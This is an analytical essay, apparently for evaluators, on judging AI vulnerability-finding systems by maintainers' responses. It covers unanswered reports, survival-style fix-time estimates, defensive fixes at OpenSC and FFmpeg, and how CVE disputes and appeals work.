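| 0 | 19 | 69.4% | 100% |
| 3 | 16 | 69.4% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| 19 | 0 | 69.4% | 69.4% |

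FuzzingBrain gives a false-positive rate of under 5 per cent, which would mean no more than three of the 62. But it attributes this rate to its own checks before reporting, so the figure can't be used as a count of rejections. The team's list of findings is a little more helpful, because it gives no status for 12 of them. If all 12 were unresolved, maintainers could have rejected seven at most, and the highest rate would be at least 88.7 per cent. This is an assumption, though, because a blank status could also mean a rejection.

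The 69 per cent is also an early figure. FuzzingBrain sent more than 40 of its reports in January, so most were less than two months old when it counted them. A later count could be higher even if the team changed nothing.

Anthropic's ledger doesn't supply the number of rejections either. Garrity broke down its 2,736 entries after the August update:

| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 202 |
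| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Duplicate | 2 |
| Disclosed to the maintainer, with no fix recorded | 2,096 |
| Not yet disclosed | 191 |

These counts add up to exactly 2,736, so the ledger had no separate status for reports that maintainers had rejected. A rejected report could have been among the 2,096 disclosed entries, along with reports that nobody had opened, or among the 245 withdrawn ones. Anthropic also withdraws entries for other reasons, so the 245 can't be used as a count of rejections.

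Even if maintainers had fixed all 629 of Anthropic's patched findings in November without replying, at least 823 other reports had neither a response nor a patch. Anthropic's lowest and highest possible confirmation rates are therefore at least 16 percentage points apart. For the 45 findings that curl assessed in November, both rates are 11.1 per cent because every finding received a verdict.

### Estimating how long a fix takes

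In May, Anthropic wrote that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. At the time, projects had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs it had reported. The average can't include the other 455, which had no patch times yet. An average taken early in a programme is bound to be short, because if the oldest report is six weeks old, no fix can have taken longer than six weeks.

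A better estimate groups reports by the month the operator sent them and includes each unfixed report for the time it has waited so far. If an operator sends 100 reports on 1 March and 200 on 1 April, then counts the fixes at the end of April, maintainers have had two months to fix the first group but only one to fix the second.

1. Both groups have waited a month. Projects fixed 10 of the March reports and 26 of the April reports in their first month, which makes 36 out of 300, or 12 per cent. The other 88 per cent remained open.
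2. Only the March group has waited a second month. It had 90 open reports left, and projects fixed 18 of them, or 20 per cent. The other 80 per cent remained open.
3. Multiplying the two open shares gives 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.704. About 70 per cent of reports should still be open after two months, so projects should have fixed about 30 per cent.

Dividing all 54 fixes by all 300 reports would give a lower figure, 18 per cent, because two-thirds of the reports have had only one month to receive a fix. The Kaplan–Meier estimate accounts for this shorter wait. Medical researchers also use it when a study ends before they know every patient's outcome.

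The method assumes that the April reports will do as well in their second month as the March reports did. They will do worse if the operator began with responsive projects and then moved on to silent ones. Suppose half of the April reports went to abandoned projects. Then 100 of the 174 reports still open will never be fixed. The method predicts 35 more fixes in May, but if projects fix 20 per cent of the other 74 reports, there will be only 15. About 20 per cent of the April reports would then be fixed within two months, instead of the predicted 30 per cent.

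Waiting longer would eventually reveal this mistake. In the meantime, the evaluator can make separate estimates for active and inactive projects, provided they sort the projects by something visible before the report went out, such as recent code changes. Sorting projects by whether they answered would make the groups depend on the result.

It also helps to separate the reports by severity, because an operator who starts sending more serious findings could see fixes arrive sooner even if projects handled reports no differently. According to Anthropic's May figures, projects had patched 14 per cent of the high- and critical-severity bugs but only 2 per cent of the rest.

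Researchers also need a rule for rejected reports, which will never lead to a fix. To measure the share of reports that projects fix within 90 days, they should keep rejected reports in the total and count them as unfixed. To measure how long maintainers take to repair a vulnerability, they should include only confirmed vulnerabilities and can measure from the day of confirmation.

Evaluators can also count the waiting time from the wrong date. Since its August update, Anthropic's public page for each finding has shown a "Discovered or logged" date, which can be earlier than the date it used to show. An evaluator who counts from that date may blame the maintainers for time the finding spent waiting at Anthropic.

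### Who can stand in for a silent project

When a project stays silent, other people can supply part of what its maintainers would have provided.

| Substitute | What it can replace | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reproduction | The maintainers' agreement that the software misbehaves | Their decision on whether the flaw is a vulnerability |
| A second contact | The whole verdict, if the person has authority in the project | Nothing, unless the contact lacks that authority |
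| A downstream distributor | A fix and a security assessment for its own package | A verdict on every other use of the software |
| Another CNA | A CVE number | The project's agreement |

When maintainers don't answer, independent reproduction is usually the easiest check to arrange. The person doing it should start from the original source code and the report, because using the operator's prepared test machine would repeat any mistake in its setup.

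A second contact, such as another maintainer or a company that employs one, is worth trying early because only this option can produce the project's own verdict. Anthropic's policy is to bring in an external vulnerability coordinator, an organisation that passes reports between finders and developers. The coordinator may know whom to ask, but its own opinion of the flaw is still an outsider's. A paying customer may also be able to reach the maintainers. During curl's July break, companies with support contracts kept their full service, and Stenberg suggested a contract to anyone who wanted him to read about an emergency before August.

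Downstream distributors, such as Linux distributions, build a project's source code and pass the result on to their own users. Some already work with maintainers on security fixes. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, says curl planned to alert a mailing list for distributors before it released the fix for its high-severity flaw in October.

A distributor can judge the risk in its own package better than an outside tester, because it knows which features it has switched on. For the same reason, its verdict may not hold for anyone else's copy. The evaluator should also confirm that the flaw is in the project's original code, since distributors sometimes add their own changes. Sometimes only the distributor can fix its copy. When a large US power company asked curl's developers to update a copy of curl's library on its Windows machines, Stenberg had to refuse, because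 only whoever had built the file knew how to replace it without breaking the application that used it.

Another CNA may be able to assign a CVE number if the project's own CNA doesn't act. Before the July break, people warned Stenberg that curl, as a CNA, had to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. He answered that curl's "root", the body above it in the CVE Program, could assign numbers in an emergency, though such a number wouldn't have reflected curl's own judgment. That month, curl needed none.

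The evaluator should record each of these substitutes under its own name. Suppose the file server's maintainers never answer, but an outside tester reproduces the crash and a Linux distribution adds a length check to its package. The evaluator can count a real defect and note that the distribution's users have a fix, but should leave the project's verdict blank and count the report as unresolved in the confirmation rate.

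A report to a project with no maintainers left will never get an answer. An evaluator can avoid this by excluding inactive projects before the first scan, such as those without a maintainer's code change in the past year. An operator that instead excludes projects after they fail to answer would be removing some of its own failures from its score, because some active projects will have ignored poor reports.

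## Fixes made without agreement that the flaw matters

Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw they consider harmless, and Anthropic's count of patched findings includes these fixes. At curl, such fixes outnumber those for vulnerabilities. When Stenberg wrote about November's scanner batch, the project had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in it. Only five of the 41 were vulnerabilities, so at least 25 of the 30 were what curl calls "just a bug".

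Most of these changes are ordinary repairs, which at least show that the maintainers agreed something was wrong, but maintainers may make a defensive fix without agreeing that anything was.

### Why maintainers fix harmless flaws

Refusing a report can take more work than fixing the flaw. To refuse the report about the long-line crash, the file server's maintainers would have to explain why the crash endangers nobody, answer the finder's objections and perhaps face an appeal over a CVE number.

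The finder can further reduce the maintainer's work by attaching a patch. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. For the first round of findings, Anthropic researchers checked each flaw and wrote the patches by hand. The maintainers then only had to decide whether they had a reason to reject a finished patch.

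A disclosure deadline adds pressure to fix a flaw even when the maintainer doubts that it matters. The maintainer knows roughly when the flaw will become public, and is more comfortable having a fix ready by then than relying on their own judgment that it is minor. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* records that when Trail of Bits reported a group of flaws to Ghostscript for Anthropic, it set a 90-day disclosure timeline with a possible 14-day extension and offered to submit the code changes itself.

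Automated scanners apply a milder but recurring pressure. Static analysers examine code without running it and raise an alert wherever they find a risky pattern. They repeat the alert on every scan until somebody changes the code or marks the alert as a false positive. On 27 April 2026 Jakub Jelen, a developer of the smart-card software OpenSC, changed its code to "make coverity happy", in the words of the project's log of code changes. Coverity, a commercial analyser, had warned that the code could write past the end of a memory area. Jelen explained that in the case it described, the call would write zero bytes and so shouldn't touch that memory. He skipped the call anyway because the program didn't need it.

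A change can also silence a scanner's alert without reducing the danger. In February 2025 Anton Moryakov sent a patch to musl, a standard library for C programs, because a scanner had labelled the function strcpy "vulnerable". His patch, which Rich Felker quotes in a reply on musl's mailing list, used a different copying function inside strcat, which adds one piece of text to the end of another. But strcat isn't given the size of the destination, so no substitution inside it can check for an overflow.

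### What a merge decision measures

When maintainers merge a change, they have decided that the project is better off with it. Their decision depends on the flaw, but also on how long the change takes to review, whether it could break anything, and how much trouble a refusal would cause. A merge is therefore weaker evidence that the flaw matters when the change is quick to review and unlikely to break anything.

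A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose half of an AI system's reports describe vulnerabilities and half describe harmless defects.

| | Small patch attached | Fix needs a redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a merge if the flaw is a vulnerability | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of a merge if the flaw is harmless | 80% | 5% |
| Chance that a merged fix was for a vulnerability | 54% | 92% |

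The last row is calculated from the two above it. For small patches it is 95 ÷ (95 + 80), or 54 per cent, barely above the evaluator's initial 50 per cent. For redesigns it is 60 ÷ (60 + 5), or 92 per cent, because few maintainers would rebuild part of a program just to satisfy a reporter. An evaluator can't know the real percentages, but can see how large each change was and who wrote it.

Merge decisions also depend on factors unrelated to security, such as coding style. Maintainers might merge a neat patch for a trivial bug while refusing a clumsy one for a serious vulnerability. The merge rate of an AI system's patches therefore doesn't measure whether the system recognises danger.

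### OpenSC's string function

Carlini and colleagues described three of their 500-plus flaws, in Ghostscript, OpenSC and the image library CGIF, and wrote that maintainers had patched all three. Two weeks later, Joe Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, asked the oss-security mailing list about them. None of the three appeared to have a CVE. The CGIF fix was in version 0.5.1, but the other two fixes hadn't been released. He didn't know whether this meant the maintainers disagreed about the flaws' importance, and he wondered whether the hundreds of unnamed findings also lacked CVEs.

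According to Carlini and colleagues, Claude found the OpenSC flaw after fuzzing the program and reading through its code had both failed. It searched for functions that often cause vulnerabilities, found several strcat calls in a row, and concluded that together they could overflow the memory set aside for the combined text. Existing fuzzers had rarely tested that line because many conditions had to hold before the program reached it. The researchers say they validated every bug before reporting it, but they describe a working demonstration only for Ghostscript and CGIF.

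OpenSC's developers replaced strcat with strlcat, which takes the size of the destination and cuts off whatever doesn't fit. Eli Schwartz replied to Malcolm the same day by quoting two sentences from the pull request, which describes strcat as "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs" and proposes using the "safe" strlcat instead. The quotation marks around "safe" are in the pull request.

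Schwartz concluded from this that the maintainers had made the change solely because they were fed up with "security report harassment". He thought they considered the change pointless and hoped it would deter AI tools that report every use of a suspect function. The two sentences he quotes support only part of this. The writer wanted fewer alerts and fewer CVEs, and the quotation marks suggest some doubt that strlcat deserves its reputation. But "solely", "harassment" and "pointless" are Schwartz's words. The writer doesn't mention AI or Anthropic, or say whether the reported overflow could happen.

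"A magnet to … CVEs" could even be a complaint about strcat itself. Mondoo's *CVE-2018-16418* describes an earlier overflow in OpenSC's string-joining code that an attacker could use to crash the program with a crafted smart card. A maintainer who remembered that flaw might have had good reason to want strcat removed. If the overflow that Claude reported was real, limiting the copy to the available space would stop it whatever the maintainer's motive.

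Malcolm's point about missing CVEs is very weak evidence of what the maintainers thought of the strcat flaw, because he was writing in February, between releases. An entry for an OpenSC flaw with a 2025 number appeared on 30 March 2026, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-49010* (2026), a page in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. To exploit that flaw, an attacker needs physical access to the computer and a crafted card or USB device. Its severity is 3.8 out of 10, and version 0.27.0 fixed it. So OpenSC does publish advisories for minor flaws, but it seems to wait until users have a fixed version to install.

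In May another OpenSC flaw received a number, CVE-2026-40510. It could be the missing CVE, since it is also an overflow and is credited to Nicholas Carlini, but the fix listed for it is not the commit that Malcolm identified, so the two flaws may be different. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-40510* (2026) shows that the record came from VulnCheck, so the number would not prove that OpenSC agreed that the flaw matters. VulnCheck's *OpenSC &lt; 0.27.0-rc1 Stack Buffer Overflow via piv_process_history() in card-piv.c* gives it low severity and a score of 1 out of 10. If they are the same flaw, VulnCheck has given a low rating to one of the three examples that Anthropic showcased as high-severity vulnerabilities.

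### FFmpeg's 1995 game codec

FFmpeg is a set of tools and libraries for playing and converting video, and many other programs use it. In 2025 Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, reported a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for LucasArts Smush, a video format from old computer games. The maintainers patched it. On 30 October FFmpeg's social media account described the patch as a fix for decoding the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault 2*, a game from 1995. The maintainers also called the finding "CVE slop", according to the Linux news site It's FOSS, and questioned whether trillion-dollar companies should use AI to find flaws in volunteers' code without providing fixes.

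Only the "CVE slop" complaint concerns the finding itself, since it suggests that the bug didn't deserve a CVE. The objection to trillion-dollar companies is about who does the work, and it would be just as fair if Big Sleep had found the worst vulnerability in FFmpeg's history. An evaluator who reads the whole dispute as a rejection of the bug would be confusing the two complaints.

The age of *Rebel Assault 2* is a poor guide to the risk. An attacker can write a malicious Smush file, put it on a website or send it to someone, and wait for a program that uses FFmpeg to open it, whether or not the victim plays the game. JFrog, a software security company, argues more generally that any application that handles a format exposes the bugs in that format's decoder. JFrog was publicising a flaw it had found in FFmpeg's decoder for MagicYUV, a little-known editing format. It says that every default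 build of FFmpeg includes this decoder and that attackers can reach it through common file types such as AVI and MKV.

Launchpad's *CVE 2013-3675* treats an earlier flaw in the same Smush decoder as a security vulnerability that let remote attackers crash the program with crafted video. This makes it hard to argue that nobody could attack FFmpeg through such an obscure format.

A reachable flaw isn't necessarily dangerous. The attacker still needs a program that includes the Smush decoder and will run it on a stranger's file, and the bug has to let the attacker do something worth the effort. A website that converts any file its users upload could be exposed, while a video player that accepts only two modern formats might never run the decoder. An evaluator can check whether either program runs it by using a harmless Smush file. The maintainers' dismissal would deserve much more weight if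 they had based it on such a test rather than on a joke about the game.

### Removing the code

A project can also stop repeated reports about a piece of code by deleting it. During the FFmpeg dispute, some people suggested dropping obscure codecs, or isolating them so that a flaw in one couldn't affect the rest of the program. Deleting codecs would conflict with FFmpeg's stated aim of playing every video file ever made. Jelen's April change to OpenSC was a very small removal. He made the code skip an unnecessary call instead of getting Coverity to classify the call as harmless.

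Removing code can greatly inflate a count of fixes. Suppose an AI system sends the file server's maintainers 20 reports about an old plug-in that hardly anyone uses. They read three, lose patience and delete the plug-in. All 20 reproducers stop working, and an operator who checks nothing else will record 20 patched findings. But the maintainers made only one decision, and they may have made it more because few people used the plug-in than because it was insecure. The evaluator should record a single removal and leave the verdict blank for every report the maintainers didn't assess.

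### How to classify a fix

For each fix, an evaluator should record whether the project called the flaw a vulnerability and, separately, why it changed the code. Maintainers can have more than one reason for a change, and a defensive motive doesn't prove they thought the flaw was harmless. Six kinds of evidence help, listed below in the order an outsider can usually check them.

| Evidence | Suggests a security fix | Suggests another reason |
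|---|---|---|
| Commit message | Explains what an attacker could do | Gives a scanner alert as the reason |
| Advisory | The project published one for this flaw | The project has released the fix and normally publishes advisories, but published none |
| Severity label | The project rated the flaw | Only the finder or an outside body rated it |
| Backport | Maintainers copied this fix alone to older releases | The fix arrived only as part of an ordinary new version |
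| Regression test | The test recreates an attack | The test covers only normal use |
| Maintainer's own words | Calls the flaw a vulnerability | Calls it harmless, or wants the reports to stop |

**Commit message.** The short note that developers write with each change can make a security fix look routine. OpenSC's notes for six changes on 8 December 2025 each credit Matteo Marini with a report, and others from that day refer to fuzzing tests. Most of them describe the problem as the use of uninitialised memory, which is memory the program reads before writing anything to it. None of these notes in OpenSC's commit archive mentions a vulnerability or a CVE. Yet the project's next releases fixed CVE-2025-13763, which covers several uses of potentially uninitialised memory that fuzzers had detected, according to Perale (2026), in *[Buildroot] [git commit branch/2026.02.x] package/opensc*. Some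 of the December changes very probably fixed flaws covered by that CVE. A bland note is therefore weak evidence against a security fix, particularly if the project was keeping the flaw private. There is strong evidence that a fix was defensive when the note gives a scanner's warning as the reason for the change and explains why the warning is wrong, as Jelen's did in April.

A project's own advisory usually settles whether its maintainers agree that the flaw matters. A missing advisory counts as evidence that they don't agree only if the project normally publishes advisories and has already released the fix.

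The evaluator has to check who chose a severity label. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-40510 opensc* (2026) gives medium priority and severity to the OpenSC flaw that VulnCheck rates low, and neither label came from OpenSC. In Anthropic's ledger, the file behind one OpenSC finding has a field called "vendor_severity" with the value "medium". "Vendor" almost certainly means the outside firm, because the page for the finding gives that firm's rating as medium and leaves the maintainer's blank, but a reader could easily take it to mean the software's vendor.

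Backporting a fix means copying it into an older release that the project still supports. This takes extra work for each release, so maintainers who backport a single change probably think users need it soon. Distributors often take a whole new version instead. In May 2026 Buildroot, a tool for building small Linux systems, moved one of its maintenance branches to OpenSC 0.27.1 and called this a "security bump". That version contained fixes for several CVEs, but also every other change since the last release, so the update doesn't show that Buildroot's maintainers considered any particular fix important.

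A **regression test** fails if an old bug returns. If the test gives the program the attacker's input, the maintainers have almost certainly seen the flaw for themselves. But some projects ask for a test with every bug fix, however trivial, and others hold back security tests for a while because a test could show attackers how to exploit the flaw.

A maintainer's clear statement about the particular flaw outweighs all other evidence except an advisory. The evaluator should quote it exactly, note who said it and where, and record other people's interpretations in a separate field.

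### Two OpenSC fixes from the same day

Two of Anthropic's later findings in OpenSC show how much a count of patches can leave out. Claude Mythos Preview found both, and Trail of Bits reviewed and reported them to the project (Anthropic, *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc*, 2026; Anthropic, *ANT-2026-2BX2DMM1 · opensc*, 2026).

| | Overflow when reading a profile | Overflow when reading a card's response |
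|---|---|---|
| Claude's severity | Low | Medium |
| Outside firm's severity | Low | Medium |
| Maintainer's severity | Low | None given |
| CVE | CVE-2026-40528 | None listed |
| Report sent | 3 March | 25 March |
| Patch released | 29 March | 29 March |
| Maintainer acknowledged | 9 May | 9 May |

Both flaws count as patched, and each acknowledgement came 41 days after the patch. But only the profile flaw has a maintainer's rating, which suggests that OpenSC's maintainers consider it a vulnerability, if a minor one. The evaluator should still check who assigned its CVE, because VulnCheck assigned another OpenSC CVE that spring. The evaluator can record that the other flaw was fixed, but not whether the maintainers consider it a vulnerability, even though Claude and the firm both thought it was the more serious of the two. Perhaps the maintainers disagreed, or perhaps nobody has written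 the advisory yet.

### Classifying the strcat and Smush fixes

The pull request for the strcat fix gives alerts and CVEs as a reason for the change, so the motive was at least partly defensive. The lack of an advisory in February is weak evidence that the flaw wasn't a vulnerability, because OpenSC hadn't yet released the fix. Anthropic called the flaw high severity, but that was the finder's rating. Neither Malcolm nor Schwartz mentions a backport or a regression test. Schwartz's explanation belongs in the field for other people's interpretations. The entry should therefore read "fixed, partly to reduce alerts; no verdict on whether it was a vulnerability". If OpenSC has since published an advisory for that commit, that would settle whether the flaw was a vulnerability without changing the recorded motive.

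The best evidence on the Smush fix is the maintainers' own description of the finding as "CVE slop", so the evaluator can't count it as a confirmed vulnerability. Press coverage described the bug as having medium impact, but this doesn't show that FFmpeg rated it that way. Calling the fix defensive would also be a stretch, because FFmpeg itself drew attention to the bug, which a project trying to avoid publicity would be unlikely to do. A project that wants to play every video file also has an ordinary reason to repair a decoder. The entry should read "fixed; maintainers publicly dismissed its importance; motive unclear". An advisory from FFmpeg would outweigh the remark, but a backport or a regression test wouldn't.

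Neither fix is easy to classify as a vulnerability or not, and an evaluator will meet many like them. The evaluator can give a minimum and a maximum count, as with unanswered reports. Suppose maintainers have fixed 60 of an AI system's findings. They confirmed 20 as vulnerabilities in advisories or clear statements, called 15 harmless, and gave no verdict on the other 25. The system therefore found between 20 and 45 flaws that the projects regard as vulnerabilities. The strcat fix would be among the 25 and the Smush fix among the 15.

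### The case for counting these fixes anyway

One argument for counting every fix is that maintainers don't change code that has nothing wrong with it, so even a grudging fix shows that the AI system found a real defect. Users may also benefit. The hosting company from the earlier example is safer once the file server checks the length of each line, even if the maintainers added the check only to end an argument.

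Most fixes are evidence of a real defect, even when maintainers don't agree that it is a security flaw. The curl team accepted most of the scanner's findings as real bugs, and FFmpeg's maintainers described their patch as a fix for a decoding problem. Maintainers can also wrongly call a flaw harmless, which makes the count of confirmed vulnerabilities too low but doesn't change the count of defects.

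But the argument fails for the most purely defensive fixes. Jelen changed OpenSC's code while explaining that the access Coverity flagged wouldn't happen. If an AI system had reported the same line, an evaluator who counted the change would have recorded a false alarm as a real defect. Such fixes become more likely as reports multiply and maintainers tire of explaining themselves.

An evaluator can distinguish the two situations by running a reproducer on the versions just before and just after the fix. If the program misbehaves only before the fix, the defect was real and the fix removed it, whatever the maintainers thought of its importance. This wouldn't have worked for the two OpenSC findings patched on 29 March, because Anthropic found both by reading code and hadn't reproduced either. For those, the evidence of a real defect is Trail of Bits' judgment and a patch whose purpose somebody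 would have to check.

Counting every fix also encourages operators to raise the total by choosing trivial flaws, attaching a two-line patch to each and writing to the maintainers repeatedly until they give in. The total would rise fastest at the projects with the least time to argue. Counting fixes with a working reproducer and fixes that the project called security fixes separately would remove most of this incentive.

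## Rejections that are disputed

A finder who objects to a rejection may disagree with the maintainers about what the software does or about whether that behavior matters. A test can often settle the first question, but it can't settle the second.

### Grounds for rejection

Maintainers usually give one of six reasons for rejecting a report. Most of these reasons combine a fact anyone can check with a judgement that is up to the project.

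| Reason given | What anyone can test | What the project judges |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour doesn't occur | Whether the reproducer works on the stated version | Nothing |
| The documentation describes it | Whether the text was there before the report | Whether a warning is enough |
| It needs access that an attacker wouldn't have | What access the attack needs | Whether to defend against someone with that access |
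| Nobody can reach the code | Whether any outside input gets there | Which builds and uses count |
| The issue is already known | Whether an earlier report describes the same flaw | Nothing |
| It is real, but the project won't fix it | Whether the defect exists | Whether a fix is worth the work |

Maintainers who say that the behaviour doesn't occur may have tested a different version or build. Someone else should run the reproducer on the exact version in the report, and more than once if the flaw depends on how memory is arranged. If maintainers say that nobody can reach the code, a single input that reaches it disproves the claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, because the tester may not have looked hard enough. A report of a known issue is a duplicate and gets the same verdict as the earlier report.

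According to Stenberg, people often report behaviour that curl's documentation describes or warns against, as with the three rejected Mythos findings. But documentation alone doesn't always justify rejecting a report. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA may decide that a well-documented and widely known default setting is not a vulnerability, but it should treat a default with surprising, poorly documented security effects as one. If an authorised user has changed a setting and the effects are well documented, the CNA should not call the result a vulnerability. The hosting company that let its customers edit the file server's settings would probably lose this argument if the manual warned against doing so. It would have a much better case if the server had shipped with a settings file that anyone could edit.

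Rejections based on access are harder to settle. The rules generally exclude physical attacks unless the product claims to defend against them, but otherwise leave much to the CNA's judgment. Their definition of a vulnerability includes the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", so even an unwritten assumption can matter, such as the file server maintainers' trust in whoever writes the settings.

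A maintainer who won't fix a flaw may still agree that it is a vulnerability, so an evaluator who counts "won't fix" as "not a vulnerability" may record a judgment the maintainer didn't make. CVE Numbering Authorities should assign a CVE number whether or not a fix exists, even for flaws in products that no longer receive fixes.

### How a finder can challenge a refusal

The CVE Program handles these disagreements through a hierarchy. Each CNA answers to a Root, and each Root to a Top-Level Root. The Council of Roots can make a final decision. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs one of the top-level hierarchies and also a CNA of last resort, which can assign a number when no other CNA has. MITRE typically does this when the supplier has no CNA or when somebody has successfully disputed a CNA's decision.

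The supplier's own CNA, if it has one, usually decides first. What the finder can do about a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public:

- **The flaw is private and the CNA says it isn't a vulnerability.** The finder has to open a dispute.
- **The flaw is private and the CNA agrees that it is a vulnerability but won't assign a number.** A finder that is itself a CNA with suitable scope can assign one without a dispute. Any finder can ask a CNA of last resort.
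- **The flaw is public and the CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours.** A Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign a number within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.

A finder who publishes a flaw can therefore get a Root's decision without opening a dispute. The rule doesn't specify when the CNA's 72 hours begin. In January, before the current rules took effect, board members said the widely quoted 72-hour limit was meant to start only after someone had determined that a vulnerability existed, according to minutes from the CVE Board (2026). An evaluator therefore can't assume that three days of silence after a report is a refusal.

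For disputes, the first version of the program's policy, published by the CVE Program (2022), sets out these steps:

1. The finder sends the CNA written reasons and evidence.
2. The CNA acknowledges them within three business days.
3. It decides within another five business days or asks for more time. If the extension exceeds 15 business days, the finder can go to the Root.
4. A finder who disagrees with the decision can take the dispute to the Root and then to the Top-Level Root, which follow the same procedure.
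5. The Council of Roots may take the case, and its decision is final. If it declines, the Top-Level Root's decision stands.

Version 2.0 replaced this policy on 2 July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, so the current deadlines may be different.

If Red Hat, as a Root, overrules a CNA on appeal and assigns a CVE number, it must clearly document the dispute in the CVE record. An evaluator who reads the whole record can then see that the project didn't assign the number.

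### What "disputed" and "rejected" mean

A disputed CVE record is still published. "Disputed" is a tag, which can be temporary or indefinite, while "rejected" is a state of the record, as three board members explain in We Speak CVE's *CVE Records States and Tags*. Whoever adds the tag must explain the disagreement in the record.

Under the 2022 policy, a supplier could dispute a CVE record if it believed the software was behaving as intended and neither side could prove its case. A CNA of last resort could also publish a record already tagged as disputed if people agreed that there was a bug but not that it was a vulnerability. The CVE Program noted in the policy that a patch doesn't prove that a vulnerability exists.

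A rejected record doesn't necessarily mean the finding was false. CNAs must reject numbers they reserved but never used, and they also reject duplicates. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted 1,648 rejected records with 2025 numbers. CNAs had never published 1,545 (94 per cent) of them. His counts also show that few disputed records were later rejected.

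| Year in the CVE number | Still disputed in January 2026 | Rejected after a dispute | Rejected, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 126 | 17 | 12% |
| 2024 | 105 | 82 | 44% |
| 2025 | 120 | 18 | 13% |

The last column shows that the tag is a poor predictor of rejection in most years. It doesn't give the chance of winning a dispute, because the counts leave out records that lost the tag and stayed published. Disputes are also rare compared with the 30,000 to 40,000 records in each of these years. Beardsley thinks that most CVEs may be fine, or that disputing one may be so much trouble that few people bother. If the trouble puts people off, the lack of a tag on a CVE from an outside body doesn't show that the project agreed with it.

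The standard wording of a rejection can be broader than the reason for it. The record for Enginsight's *CVE-2025-15446* states that further investigation "showed that it was not a security issue". But according to its notes, the vendor said the flaw affected a different vendor, and the researcher couldn't prove his claim. An evaluator should score that claim as unproven.

Other databases can also keep listing a CVE after it is rejected. Open WebUI, whose software had two CVEs withdrawn, found that the Vulners database still linked those CVEs to other people's Python packages that depend on Open WebUI. Open WebUI has an interest in clearing its name, but anyone can check a CVE's status on the official CVE list, and an evaluator should do so on the day of the count.

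A contributor to the oss-security mailing list complained in November 2025 that disputes have "no nuance", often stay open perpetually and seem to end without a definitive answer. The CVE Board has discussed letting a group with several perspectives make final decisions, but other members preferred to keep showing both sides in the record. Showing both sides is less convenient for someone who wants a yes or no, but more useful to an evaluator, who can see which part of the disagreement is testable.

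### Confirming a flaw to avoid an appeal

curl's maintainers have discussed dismissing all low-severity issues. Stenberg writes that they can't, because the CVE Program has an appeals process, and if curl doesn't give an actual vulnerability a number, "someone else will do it". He means true vulnerabilities. But maintainers who doubt that a flaw is a vulnerability face the same threat of an appeal, and they may confirm it for that reason.

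Suppose the file server's maintainers need two hours to write an advisory for a borderline flaw and half an hour to refuse it. If one refusal in five leads to an appeal that takes ten hours, refusing takes an average of 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5 hours. The maintainers therefore save half an hour on average by issuing a CVE they think is unwarranted. They also get to write the description and choose the severity, which an outside CNA might otherwise do.

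The outside CNA may have doubts too. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign a number, so that people can identify and discuss the issue. As a result, some CVE records exist because a CNA was unsure. Under the rules, the outside CNA should also try to notify the supplier. In October 2025, VulDB's CNA team responded to criticism of its assignments by saying that it had emailed the vendor beforehand, but such an email doesn't show that the vendor agreed.

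Appeals mostly add confirmations, because finders have a reason to contest refusals but few people have a reason to contest a generous low-severity rating. An evaluator can limit this effect by counting low-severity CVEs separately and reading the discussion behind them, where it is public. If a maintainer wrote "we don't think this matters, but we'll assign a number", the evaluator should record those words beside the confirmation.

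### Two appeals with opposite results

Two recent disputes show what an appeal can and can't settle. Neither is known to involve an AI-found flaw.

Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, describes curl's first dispute since it became a CNA. It concerned how curl checks certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. A wildcard certificate for *.example.com covers names such as www.example.com. curl wrongly accepted one for ".example.com", a name with nothing before the dot. To exploit this, an attacker would have needed all of the following:

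1. The victim's program had to visit an address that began with a dot, perhaps after a redirect from a malicious server.
2. The victim's computer had to find an address for that name. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, so somebody would usually have to add it to a file on the victim's machine.
3. The victim's copy of curl had to use one of the encryption libraries affected by the bug.
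4. The attacker had to run an impostor server with a matching wildcard certificate.

curl fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and added tests for exactly this scenario. The maintainers then discussed whether it deserved a CVE and decided that the conditions were too unlikely. The reporter appealed, and MITRE contacted curl on 10 February 2026. It asked for curl's reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, and each time Stenberg sent much the same answer with a link to the public discussion. On 24 June, 134 days after the first message, MITRE agreed with curl that the bug was not a vulnerability.

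Both sides agreed that curl's certificate check was wrong, so an evaluator should count the report as a real defect. The appeal was about the access an attacker would need, since curl's stated reason for the rejection was that the attack required a local attacker with privileges. MITRE's notice repeats this reason without adding any analysis, so it is good evidence that curl's judgement was defensible but weak evidence that the attack is impossible. The case also shows that a regression test can recreate an attack even when the project doesn't regard the flaw as a vulnerability.

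A project that has already explained its decision in public can answer appeals like this one with little effort. curl could send the same link three times. A project that had rejected the report in a private one-line email would have had to reconstruct its reasoning months later, and might have given in.

The other dispute went against the vendor. The CVE Board's minutes from 7 January 2026 give an anonymized account of it. A researcher reported an issue to a vendor that was its own CNA, and the vendor initially didn't regard it as a vulnerability. Another CNA opened a dispute on the researcher's behalf, and MITRE put the two CNAs in contact. They disagreed about whether a vulnerability existed, and there was a request for more time to work with the researcher and the open-source maintainer. The CNA that had opened the dispute eventually published a CVE record.

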